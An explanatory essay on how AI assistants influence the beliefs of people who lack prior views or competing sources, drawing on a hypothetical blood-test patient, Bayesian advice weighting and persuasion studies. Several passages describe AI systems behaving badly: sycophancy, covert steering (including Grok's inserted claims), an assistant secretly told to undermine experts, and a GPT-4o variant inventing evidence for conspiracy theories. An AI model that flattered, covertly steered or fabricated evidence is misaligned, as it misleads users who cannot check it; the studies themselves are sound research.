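# AI influence on beliefs when users have no competing source

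## What it means for an AI answer to have no competitor

People increasingly ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about things they know nothing about. A third of American adults have used a chatbot for health information, according to two polls that Scientific American cites. Much of the research on how chatbots change minds concerns politics, where people usually have opinions already and hear from other sources before and after. An assistant may have more influence over what a person ends up believing when that person has no opinion and no other source.

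Suppose a patient has routine blood work one morning, and at eleven that night her phone alerts her that the results are on the clinic's website. One line, in red, reads "ALT 68, high" next to the reference range, 7 to 55, which usually covers the middle 95% of results in healthy people. She does not know what ALT is. It is an enzyme found mostly in liver cells, and it leaks into the blood when something damages them. Fatty liver, a common medicine, viral hepatitis or even hard exercise can raise it. The clinic is closed, so she asks an AI assistant what the line means. Within seconds she has four clear paragraphs, which are most of what she knows about the subject that night.

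Real patients do much the same. WBHM's *Lab results confusing?* describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee. Her results appeared online the day of her test, because US federal law requires health organisations to release them immediately. Her doctor wrote the next day that the tests were fine overall. Miller asked about two odd values and, while she waited for a reply, put the results into Claude, which reported nothing alarming. The doctor ordered a repeat test four weeks and a couple of follow-up messages later, and it came back normal. Unlike the invented patient, who has only the red line, Miller had her doctor's general reassurance before she asked Claude.

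### Three conditions

The answer she gets is uncontested because three conditions hold together.

She has no firm prior. A prior is what a person believes about a question, and how firmly, before hearing an answer. She assumes red is bad and knows that livers matter, but she can't tell from that whether 68 is trivial or dangerous. A hepatology nurse who read the same four paragraphs would notice if they were wrong.

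She also has no competing source, meaning one that she can consult, does consult, and understands well enough to weigh against the assistant's answer. David Rand, a Cornell researcher who studies AI persuasion, did have one when he used AI to choose candidates in a school board election, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026). He checked his picks with friends who followed local politics more closely, and they endorsed his reasoning. Even if he knew little about the candidates beforehand, his friends could have told him he was wrong.

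And no feedback reaches her before she acts. Feedback is information that arrives after an answer and shows whether it was right. A repeat blood test is feedback, whereas her doctor's view that the value is nothing to worry about is a competing answer. If the assistant has led her to stop taking a medicine, an accurate correction two months later may come too late to help.

Any of these conditions can easily occur without the others. A tourist who asks an assistant for the way to the station has no prior belief about the route and asks nobody else, but finds out within ten minutes whether the directions were good. Someone devoted to a diet has very firm prior beliefs about it and may never get any feedback.

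### Four ways a rival can be missing

"No competing source" covers several situations that call for different remedies. For example, adding a link to the answer would help some users but not others.

Some questions fall into data voids, where little or no reliable material exists or can be found, so poor material can dominate the results. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, went through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration, the chatbot replied that one Senate candidate had published less detailed material on it, so it had not assigned her generic party positions. If it had made up a position, Johnson would have found little to check it against. Other voters told NPR that they use chatbots specifically for down-ballot races with thin news coverage. A second source does not always provide an independent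 check. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots for The Washington Post on addresses in every US county. They found frequent errors, often because the chatbots cited websites that had apparently used AI. A voter who clicked through to such a site would find the same mistake there.

**A competing source exists, but the user does not look for it.** Voter registration deadlines, for example, vary by state, and the office that administers each deadline also publishes it. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on common voter questions in early 2026 and found no verifiable factual errors in 402 responses. Yet ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its responses. The figure was 88.2% for the question of where to vote, because an assistant that does not know the voter's address has to send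 them to the official lookup tool. On most other questions, ChatGPT answered correctly but did not direct the voter to the office that could confirm the answer.

**A competing source exists, but the user cannot understand it.** A tenant receives court papers in an eviction case, with a response form that asks about "affirmative defenses". The statute is free to read online, but she doesn't understand it, so if an assistant tells her to tick the wrong box, she won't notice that the statute contradicts the advice. More sources may not help such a person. During the States United tests, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the explanation of which link was authoritative disappeared.

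**Sometimes a competing answer comes late.** A self-employed designer asks an assistant whether she can deduct her rent, files her tax return based on the answer, and hears from the tax office the following year. In medicine, the later answer usually comes from a doctor. Michigan Public (2026) describes a patient who got a low result on a blood test she had bought herself. She messaged her doctor, who told her to make an appointment, and she waited two months for it.

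The patient with the red line fits more than one of these descriptions. Her doctor will give an opinion later. She could check medical websites tonight, but she has not opened them, and if she did, she might find a paragraph on hepatocellular injury that she could not use. WBHM quotes a neuroradiologist, Justin Honce, on how hard it is for patients without medical training to tell when a chatbot has made a mistake.

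### The contrast with a presidential election

By contrast, a voter who asks an assistant about the two main presidential candidates has probably held a view for months and hears the opposite one from advertisements, news and relatives. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. When the team that ran the experiment tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. This fits the idea that people with weaker prior views are easier to influence, but the two cases also differ in other ways, including party loyalty.

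Broockman and Kalla examined that ambiguity in *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*. Campaign messages might fail because partisans refuse to budge, or because people already know so much about a famous candidate that one more fact adds little. They showed 291 messages to more than 100,000 people during the 2020 presidential race, and the results favoured the second explanation. In an interview, Niskanen Center's *When information about candidates persuades voters*, one of the researchers says that each new piece of information matters less as an election approaches and voters learn more. Field evidence on the size of the effect is consistent with this. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimated that personal contact by campaigns had an average persuasive effect of zero. One of the rare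 exceptions was contact long before election day, and that effect faded.

Chatbots can still change people's opinions on contested subjects in some settings. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants, two issues Americans often hear debated. After a single chat, typically of seven turns, opinion had moved by about 14 and 20 percentage points respectively. Participants already had views on these issues, but nobody argued against the chatbot during the chat or the survey question right after it. The absence of a competing source may therefore matter a good deal even for people who already hold a view, and a study that compares "informed" with "uninformed" users can easily confuse a lack of prior knowledge with the lack of a competing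 source.

The effect can be much smaller outside the survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a working assistant that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered an opening. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive chat. The researchers would expect an even smaller effect in a high-profile election. It would be a mistake to assume the effect is as small for the patient, who raises her subject herself and gets a full answer. The covert arguments had little effect partly because basic income seldom came up and got only a brief mention when it did.

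### Two claims to test separately

The worry about uncontested answers contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that the AI changes the beliefs of people like the patient more than those of people who have views and other sources. The other is that when the AI is wrong, other people and later events correct the mistake less often. Rand may have taken nearly all of the AI's suggestions about the school board, but his friends could have caught an error. A sceptical patient might shift only slightly toward a wrong answer and then keep that small error for years.

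A simple product shows where each claim belongs. For a given question, the chance that a user is left with a false belief from the assistant is

$$P(\text{lasting error}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{uncorrected} \mid \text{wrong, adopted}).$$

The claim about movement concerns the middle factor, and the claim about correction concerns the last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant is wrong 5% of the time. If uninformed users adopt 80% of its wrong answers and 75% of those go uncorrected, 3% of their questions end in a lasting error. If informed users adopt 20% and 25% of those go uncorrected, the figure is 0.25%, twelve times lower, although the assistant is equally accurate for both groups. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would bring the uninformed users down to 0.3%, close to the informed users' original 0.25%. The first factor,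 the error rate, can therefore outweigh the other two. It also varies by question, since an assistant is likely to err more where reliable material is scarce.

Testing the claim about movement requires choosing what to measure. Persuasion is a change in a stated belief or attitude after a message, while reliance is following a source's advice in a decision. The patient might come to believe her ALT is harmless and still ring the clinic in the morning, because a phone call takes little effort. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people that used a fictional scenario so nobody could have prior opinions about it, found that cues which changed persuasion did not detectably change reliance. Researchers who record only opinions may therefore misjudge what people will do.

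Results on whether people are easier to persuade when they know little about a topic are mixed too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed participants mock search pages on disputed health topics. AI summaries that stressed benefits shifted the attitudes of people unfamiliar with the topic more than those of people who knew it, while summaries that stressed harms had about the same effect on both groups.

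The claim about correction is harder to study because researchers must follow people after the conversation ends to see whether they came across a better answer and recognised it as better. A survey taken minutes after a chat cannot show this. Counting how often an assistant names an official website, as States United did, is useful, but it measures only whether users were pointed to a source that could correct the answer, not whether they consulted it.

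### Influence is not the same as harm

Both claims could be true and the patient could still be better off for having asked. She knows nothing about liver enzymes. If her own guess about the red line is no better than a coin toss and the assistant is right nine times in ten, she is better off believing it, and a good outcome would involve a large shift in her views. Yamil Velez, who led the covert persuasion experiment, told The New York Times, in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours at the county clerk's office. The patient's alternatives at eleven at night are to search the web, guess, or go without an answer.

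Some evidence suggests that people learn as much from a chatbot as from a search engine, although a chatbot returns one fluent answer and a search engine returns a list of sources. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with one or the other. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. The issues included immigration, climate change and vaccines, on which good material is abundant, so the result is weaker evidence about a county race that no newspaper covered. An assistant may also make further information seem easier to get. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found in *BallotBot* that a chatbot about ballot initiatives had this effect on people with little prior knowledge,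 but only when they had learned how well they had done at first with the bot.

An assistant can influence people without harming them. People overrely on an assistant when they follow its wrong advice and could have done better without it. If the assistant wrongly tells the patient that her result needs no follow-up, she has overrelied on it only if she would otherwise have done something better, such as calling her doctor. An ordinary mistake by the assistant can lead to overreliance, and so can two more systematic faults.

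Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they seem to want or expect to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Johnson, the West Virginia voter, told NPR that ChatGPT is "just kind of a people pleaser". Users who have no opinion can still hope for a particular answer, which gives a sycophantic assistant something to agree with. If the patient adds "it's probably just the wine at the weekend, isn't it?", she has shown which answer she would like.

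Steering means moving users, without telling them, toward a position that the model holds or that its owner or a third party wants. Velez and colleagues begin with a crude example from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone who asks about baseball can see that South Africa does not belong in the reply. If an assistant's owner sold follow-up blood tests, the assistant could recommend one to the patient, and she would have no similar sign that she was being steered, because a follow-up test is an ordinary thing to mention in an answer about ALT.

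## How much weight an uninformed person gives a single source

The patient with the red line should give the assistant's answer more weight the less she knew beforehand and the more reliable the answer is. Statistics has a standard rule for combining these two factors. The rule describes an ideal reasoner, so it serves here as a benchmark against which to compare what people actually do.

### Combining a belief with a report

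Suppose a user has a question with a numerical answer, such as how many weeks she can wait before repeating a blood test. In this invented example, she would guess 4 and the assistant's answer is 8. The precision of each figure is one divided by its variance. A figure that is typically off by half a week has a variance of 0.25 and a precision of 4, while one that is typically off by a week has a precision of 1. Let $p_0$ be the precision of her guess and $p_1$ the precision of the assistant's answer.

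If the errors in the two figures follow bell curves and are unrelated, Bayes' theorem makes the plausibility of any candidate answer $x$ proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_0(x-\text{prior})^2+p_1(x-\text{report})^2\right]\right).$$

The best estimate is the $x$ that makes the square bracket smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_0(x-\text{prior})+p_1(x-\text{report})=0$, which rearranges to

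$$\text{new belief}=\frac{p_0\times\text{prior}+p_1\times\text{report}}{p_0+p_1}.$$

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the report, with weight $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$ on the report. Its precision is $p_0+p_1$.

Suppose the report has a precision of 1. A hepatology nurse who would also have guessed 4 weeks, but with a precision of 4, gives the report 1/5 of the weight, or 20%, and moves to 4.8 weeks. The patient's guess is typically off by about three weeks, a precision of 0.1, so she gives the report 1/1.1 of the weight, about 91%, and moves to 7.6 weeks. Both apply the same rule, so the patient is no more gullible than the nurse.

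A second source of equal precision changes the patient's position a great deal. The denominator becomes 0.1 + 1 + 1, and the assistant's share drops from 91% to about 48%. The nurse's reliance on the assistant only falls from 20% to 17%. (These figures assume that the two sources do not share their mistakes.)

If the report is too high by $b$, the belief ends up too high by $b$ times the report's weight. An assistant that overestimates by three weeks raises the patient's belief by 2.7 weeks and the nurse's by 0.6. With a second, unbiased source, the patient's error falls to 1.4 weeks.

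The same rule applies to later corrections. After reading the answer, the patient has a precision of 1.1 and the nurse has 5, so the patient's view has moved much further, but she should hold it more loosely. If her doctor later gives her a figure with a precision of 1, she should give it 48% of the weight. An ideal reasoner who is easy to mislead is therefore also easy to correct if someone gives her the right information.

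### Guessing how good the source is

In practice the patient doesn't know $p_1$ and has to guess it from source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the assistant seems to her. That may have little to do with how accurate the assistant is on liver enzymes.

If she takes the assistant to be ten times as precise as it is, its weight rises only from 91% to 99%, because she was already accepting nearly all of its answer. But the precision of her belief afterwards is 10.1, so the doctor's later figure gets 9% of the weight instead of the 48% it should have had. When someone knows almost nothing, overrating a source barely changes how far she moves toward its answer, but it makes her much harder to correct later.

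If the patient instead underrates the assistant, treating it as a tenth as precise as it is, the weight she gives it falls from 91% to 50%. The same mistake lowers the weight the nurse gives it from 20% to 2%. The drop is about 41 percentage points for the patient and 18 for the nurse, so on these numbers credibility should matter more to people who have little prior belief.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles with different sources named at the end. An article on whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription named a medical journal in some booklets and a mass-circulation picture magazine in others. One on atomic submarines named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately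 afterwards and four weeks later, and 61 of them attended all three sessions.

Immediately after reading, the net share of cases in which opinion moved toward the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The students had learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of quiz questions correctly, so the source's name affected how much they accepted rather than how much they learned. Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people still remember the content but stop associating it with its source. A user who sensibly discounts a chatbot's answer might therefore remember the answer a month later but no longer discount it.

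These students already had opinions, because the researchers had picked topics on which the class was fairly evenly split. In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of later work done under widely varying conditions and concluded that credible sources generally persuade more, though under some conditions less credible sources do. To explain the variation, researchers most often studied characteristics of the message and the audience.

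The closest evidence on people without a prior attitude is a meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, which pooled 53 data sets covering about 4,500 people. Each study told some participants that a message came from a credible source and others that it came from a non-credible one, then measured their attitudes at least twice. The table gives the difference in persuasion between the two sources, in standard deviations. The later measurement came about two weeks after the message on average.

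| Audience | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Credibility made by far the largest difference to people with neither an attitude nor much knowledge, which is the direction the rule predicts. But the comparison is across studies, and the topic may explain some of the difference. Studies of people with no prior attitude used topics such as fictitious products and foreign political disputes, while studies of people with one used topics like abortion and gun control. The figures also measure only the gap between a trusted source and a distrusted one, not how much weight either source got.

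The effect of credibility also fell by more than half in the least informed group. What faded was mostly the advantage of a credible source, not the persuasive effect of the message itself. In the studies that included a message with no source attached, that message's effect shrank by only 0.07 standard deviations over a similar interval.

The patient may care far more about her liver than a student cares about a fictitious product. Kumkale and colleagues found two data sets in which people had no prior attitude and the topic mattered to them personally. In these, the credibility gap held steady, at 0.73 and then 0.76. But both data sets came from a single experiment that took its second measurement on the same day as the first, so they are little help in predicting what the patient will believe in a month.

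### People with a first estimate discount advice

Other experiments measure the weight itself. In a judge-advisor study, a line of research that Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) review in *Advice taking and decision-making*, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the participant moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{first}}{\text{advice}-\text{first}}.$$

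This is the same quantity as $p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, observed from the outside.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 students guess the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them each question again with their own answer and that of another student picked at random. His sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened, with a first guess of 1905 and advice of 1830. Averaging the two gives a date within two years of the correct one, 1869, while applying the study's average advice weight of 0.27 gives 1885. Because the advisers came from much the same population as the participants, the recommended weight was about one half. Twenty-eight of the 30 students gave advice less weight than that on average, although they earned a bonus for accuracy.

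Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found this discounting. Yaniv reports that their participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. According to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), average weights in this literature commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3. They model each decision as a choice between ignoring the advice, adopting it fully and compromising, so an average of 0.27 need not describe what anyone typically does. The underweighting may be worse than it looks in some studies, because, as *Context of advice* points out, even a weight of one half is too little when the advisers are experts.

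Judge-advisor studies ask everyone to give a numerical estimate before they receive advice, including people who would otherwise never have formed a view. The formula uses that first estimate, but the patient typed her question without guessing anything, so she may not have one. The studies therefore don't establish that people are stubborn or that the worry about AI answers is overdone.

Yaniv's explanation of why people discount advice suggests that the patient would discount it less. People can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's reasons, so their own opinion seems better supported. Consistent with this, his more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more. The patient has hardly any reasons of her own to recall, and the assistant gives her four paragraphs of reasons, whereas Yaniv's participants saw only a number. She could well find the assistant's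 opinion better supported than her own, though experiments with AI advisers would be needed to test this.

The rule gives a report the same weight however surprising it is, but Yaniv found that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own estimate. This can be sensible, because a wildly different answer is a reason to doubt its source. Someone who thinks two towns are 10 miles apart will consider a suggestion of 15 but question one of 80. A person with no estimate can't do this. If the assistant told the patient to wait 30 weeks, she would have no reason to find the figure odd.

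The other departure is that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight, according to earlier results described by Yaniv (2012). For a participant who is exactly as reliable as each adviser, that weight should rise from 67% with two advisers to 89% with eight. Adding sources may therefore help people with a view of their own less than expected from this calculation. The finding does not show how someone without a view would use the added sources.

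The rule describes people poorly when they know almost nothing. With a prior precision of 0.001, even a source with a precision of 0.1 gets 99% of the weight, so its credibility should scarcely matter. Yet in the meta-analysis, credibility mattered most to the least informed people. Some of them presumably rejected the source they distrusted and stayed undecided. The rule can represent indecision only as a very imprecise belief, and a patient deciding whether to phone the clinic or go to bed may not keep track of how imprecise her belief is.

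### Choosing whom to trust

Philosophers have asked how a layperson could judge $p_1$ well. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson may not have done the research behind an expert's claim, may lack the training to do it, may be unable to tell whether it was done well, and may not even understand it. Testing whether a doctor is competent, for example, generally takes a doctor's knowledge. A layperson can ask another doctor, but then she is relying on that doctor instead.

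In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful. He considers a novice who faces two experts with conflicting claims and lists five kinds of evidence she could use to choose between them. The patient has only one assistant, so whether Goldman's hope applies to them depends largely on which of the five kinds of evidence still work with a single source.

A novice can rarely evaluate an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises belong to a field she does not know. She may still be able to follow a debate between two experts. If one answers every objection and the other does not, the first probably knows more. A patient who consults only an AI assistant cannot make this comparison and can judge only how well the assistant writes. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are an unreliable sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. Every current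 chatbot writes fluently, even on topics it handles badly.

Using **agreement among experts** as evidence requires other experts who are at least partly independent. A guru's followers all repeat the guru, so counting them adds no evidence. In Goldman's formal version, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. *When experts disagree* (2006) disputes his argument and holds that the principle he draws from it is not true in general.

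**Credentials and ratings** can help the patient judge a source without a second opinion on her ALT, but only if someone competent has already assessed that source. Her doctor's medical licence shows that this has happened. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent would be a published test of its answers to questions like hers, if she knew of one and could interpret it.

A novice can ask who pays a source without consulting anyone else in the field. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows about a conflict of interest has a reason to give the source less weight, but she still doesn't know the right answer and has no other source to rely on instead.

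Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. Only specialists can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but people there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who cannot diagnose a car can tell that it runs after the repair. Judging a track record doesn't require a second expert, but it does require feedback, and the patient has never asked about a liver enzyme before. She may have seen the assistant succeed many times with recipes and emails, which she could check herself. She may naturally extend that trust to blood tests, but those successes don't show whether the assistant is reliable about them.

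Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. That would help limit a bad adviser's influence, but only among people who find out when the advice was wrong.

### The case for deferring anyway

Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts. He argues that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder, less tested beliefs, and so would be less rational. In his view, even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. A patient whose doctors disagree may find it hard to choose between them, but still should not make a diagnosis alone, or "even read up some about his problem" and then make one. On this view, the patient who gives a competent answer 91% of the weight is behaving well, and one who weighted it equally with an uninformed guess would be making a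 mistake.

Hardwig adds that a layperson's good reasons for deferring to an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for his conclusion. Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. The weighting rule also treats a report as evidence in its own right, since the report moves the listener's estimate. The dispute makes little difference to whether the layperson should defer, and both Hardwig and Almassi can accept that she should.

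The rule gives a way to work out how bad a source can be before deferring to it does harm. Suppose a person applies the rule without knowing that the report has a bias of $b$. Her average squared error is then $1/(p_0+p_1)$, plus the square of $b$ times the report's weight. Had she ignored the report, it would have been $1/p_0$. Comparing the two, she does better by listening as long as

$$b^2<\frac{1}{p_0}+\frac{1}{p_1}.$$

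For the patient, the right-hand side is 11, so she gains from asking unless the bias exceeds about 3.3 weeks. For the nurse, it is 1.25, so a bias of more than 1.1 weeks leaves her worse off than keeping her own guess. The assistant whose answers run three weeks too long therefore helps the patient slightly on average and harms the nurse, even though its bias shifts the patient's belief more than four times as far as the nurse's.

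This defence works only if the source knows more about the question than she does and any bias is small compared with her ignorance. The inequality also assumes that she has judged the source's precision correctly. If she greatly overrates it, she will resist her doctor's correction later, and a calculation about a single answer leaves out that harm. If she could have phoned a nurse line tonight, the assistant has to do better than that call would have.

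According to Hardwig, a layperson cannot defer to experts if she cannot find out who they are, and she should suspend judgment, if she can, where the best experts disagree. She may also refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome or is not speaking in good faith. He thinks such bias or bad faith matters more for laypeople than for colleagues, who can test the expert's arguments on their merits. A patient whose only source is an AI assistant may not learn that experts disagree unless the assistant tells her.

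His account also requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. If the assistant is repeating a guideline written by hepatologists who have studied the data, the chain is sound even though the patient understands none of the evidence. If it has instead produced a plausible number of weeks without such a source, the chain has no expert for her to defer to, even though the four paragraphs may read exactly the same.

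## Experiments on people who start with little or no opinion

In most advice-taking experiments, participants start with their own estimate and tend to discount other people's advice. To study people with no prior opinion, *Personalized to Persuade* uses a fictional city, Harborview, where climate change will make existing floods worse. A proposed system called StormShield would use sensors to predict sudden rises in the water and adjust the city's barriers automatically. A group of experts has assessed the project's risks and recommends a budget to cover them. That budget would leave less money for other public services.

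The 407 participants, all from the UK, read the experts' assessment, said whether they would approve the budget, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then asked an AI assistant questions. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, and it used the same prepared counterarguments with everyone. The researchers had also told it not to openly disagree with the experts or recommend a decision, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to look at the budget again. Participants then made both judgments again.

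Before the chat, 291 people approved the budget and 116 rejected it. Afterwards, 166 of the 291 (57%) switched to rejecting it, with rates from 54% to 60% across four versions of the assistant. Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it (9.5%) switched to approving it. Overall approval fell from 71% to 33%. The study took most people about twelve minutes.

Confidence in the experts fell much less, from 67 to 60 on average. The two results are compatible because someone can respect the experts and still think their budget is too large. A small shift in opinion can also reverse a yes-or-no decision if the person was nearly undecided.

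### Why the plain assistant did best

The four versions differed in tone and tailoring. The warm ones opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored ones explained the counterarguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The version with neither feature lowered confidence in the experts the most, although the researchers had expected both features to strengthen this effect.

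| Average fall in confidence (points) | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The researchers offer several explanations but tested none of them. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, and earlier work found that people who want to be accurate are persuaded more by a competent but cold source than by a warm, less competent one. Praise and personal references may have seemed like a sales tactic, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less able. Participants did rate the plain assistant slightly higher on honesty and lack of bias, but the difference could be due to chance. Tailoring may also have diluted the argument, because it added about 21 words to answers of about 97, and an analogy to someone's hobby isn't relevant to whether a flood budget is too high.

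Dilution cannot explain why the warm and tailored version regained most of the lost persuasive effect, since it contained the same extra words. The researchers suggest that personal references suit a friendly assistant but sound odd from a neutral one. With only about 100 people per version, the ranking may change in a larger study. For instance, adding warmth alone reduced the effect by an estimated 7.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 14.3. A safer conclusion is that the assistant needed neither warmth nor personal information to be persuasive.

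### What the invented city can show

Unlike the patient with the red line, these participants had a competing source, because they had just read what the experts thought, but the assistant still changed their decisions. However, they saw the experts' views only once, in a written summary, while the assistant came last and answered questions, and no expert replied to it. Under the weighting rule, a person who knows only what one source has told her should give a second, equally good source about half the weight, so a large shift doesn't require special deference to AI. The experiment can't establish the researchers' suggestion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, because no participant heard from the assistant before the experts.

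No one in the study heard the same counterarguments from a human or read them as plain text, so a city official with the same talking points might have been just as persuasive. The study also had no group that simply made the decision twice, so some of the switching may have come from reconsidering, or from guessing that the survey expected a change.

Participants also had nothing at stake, since Harborview is fictional and a poor decision carried no penalty. A patient worried about her liver might examine an answer more carefully, or she might seize on a reassuring one, and the experiment can't show which. The decisions had no correct answer by design, so the switches show that participants relied on the assistant but not that they relied on it too much.

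The experiment's main weakness as evidence that uninformed people are easier to influence is that all the participants knew equally little about flood barriers. It shows that people with almost no prior opinion can change their minds a great deal, but without a better-informed comparison group, it doesn't show that they change more than others would. The researchers say that unfamiliarity may have made participants easier to influence, and they call for studies that vary prior knowledge.

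### Less certain people moved further

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared people who were more and less sure. In the study, 304 Americans each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debate forum. They rated each statement on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, read an AI response, and then rated the statement again.

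The surer participants were at the start, the less influence they reported, the less their ratings shifted toward the AI's position, and the less often they changed sides. These were all three of the study's measures. Starting ratings within 25 points of the middle also moved substantially more than those further out, most visibly for factual claims. Of the experiments described here, this one most directly supports the idea that a weak prior opinion increases an AI answer's effect.

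Some of that pattern comes from the scale. Someone who starts at 95 and hears the AI agree can rise by only 5 points, while someone at 55 can rise by 45. A person at 45 also needs to move only 6 points to change sides, while a person at 5 needs to move 46, so uncertain people would change sides more often even if the AI moved everyone by the same distance. The reports of influence avoid this problem, but they depend on people knowing what influenced them.

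Less certain participants were also more likely to move away from the AI's position and to misread which side it had taken. Across the study, 19% of responses went against the AI, and participants misread its position in about 10% of cases. Weak beliefs may therefore be easier to change in general, including through misunderstanding.

This study could not record a lack of opinion like the patient's. The slider could not be left at 50, so even participants with no idea had to pick a side. On the factual claims, the AI was always right. Participants' accuracy on these claims rose from 63% to 80%, which is a benefit, but the study does not show how far the same people would have followed the AI if it had been wrong.

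Wu and colleagues also varied how the AI wrote. Some responses gave one fact and one source, while others gave several of each along with statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The model's default tone was neutral, and it rarely hedged unless the researchers asked it to. Detailed answers moved people more than brief ones. Neutral answers moved beliefs by 15.6 points on average, emphatic ones by 13.2, and hedged ones by 10.6. These differences were much larger among people who began unsure. If the same holds for blood tests, hedging would affect the patient more than it would affect a hepatology nurse.

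### Unsure people can move in either direction

People's openness to persuasion would matter less if they moved mainly toward the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

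In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. Average belief started at about 55, rising by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and falling by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Chance could easily explain the difference in size between these two shifts. The truth did have one advantage, since 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

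The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, with shifts of 11.9 points toward the theory and 12.9 away from it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the shift toward the theory fell to 4.6 points, while the shift away was 11.0. Accurate arguments for a false theory were harder to make, but they still had a small effect because true facts can mislead when presented without context.

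After the AI had promoted a theory, participants in these experiments read that it might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Like the original persuasion, it changed beliefs easily, as the weighting rule predicts for people with weak priors. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes, addressed every false claim, and included an admission that the first AI might have misled them. The patient asking about her liver would get no such help if the AI's answer were wrong.

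Participants' willingness to post in favour of a theory did not always change as much as their belief in it. In the fourth experiment, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. Arguments against the theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most about 9 points with any of the four AI models tested, although three of them raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

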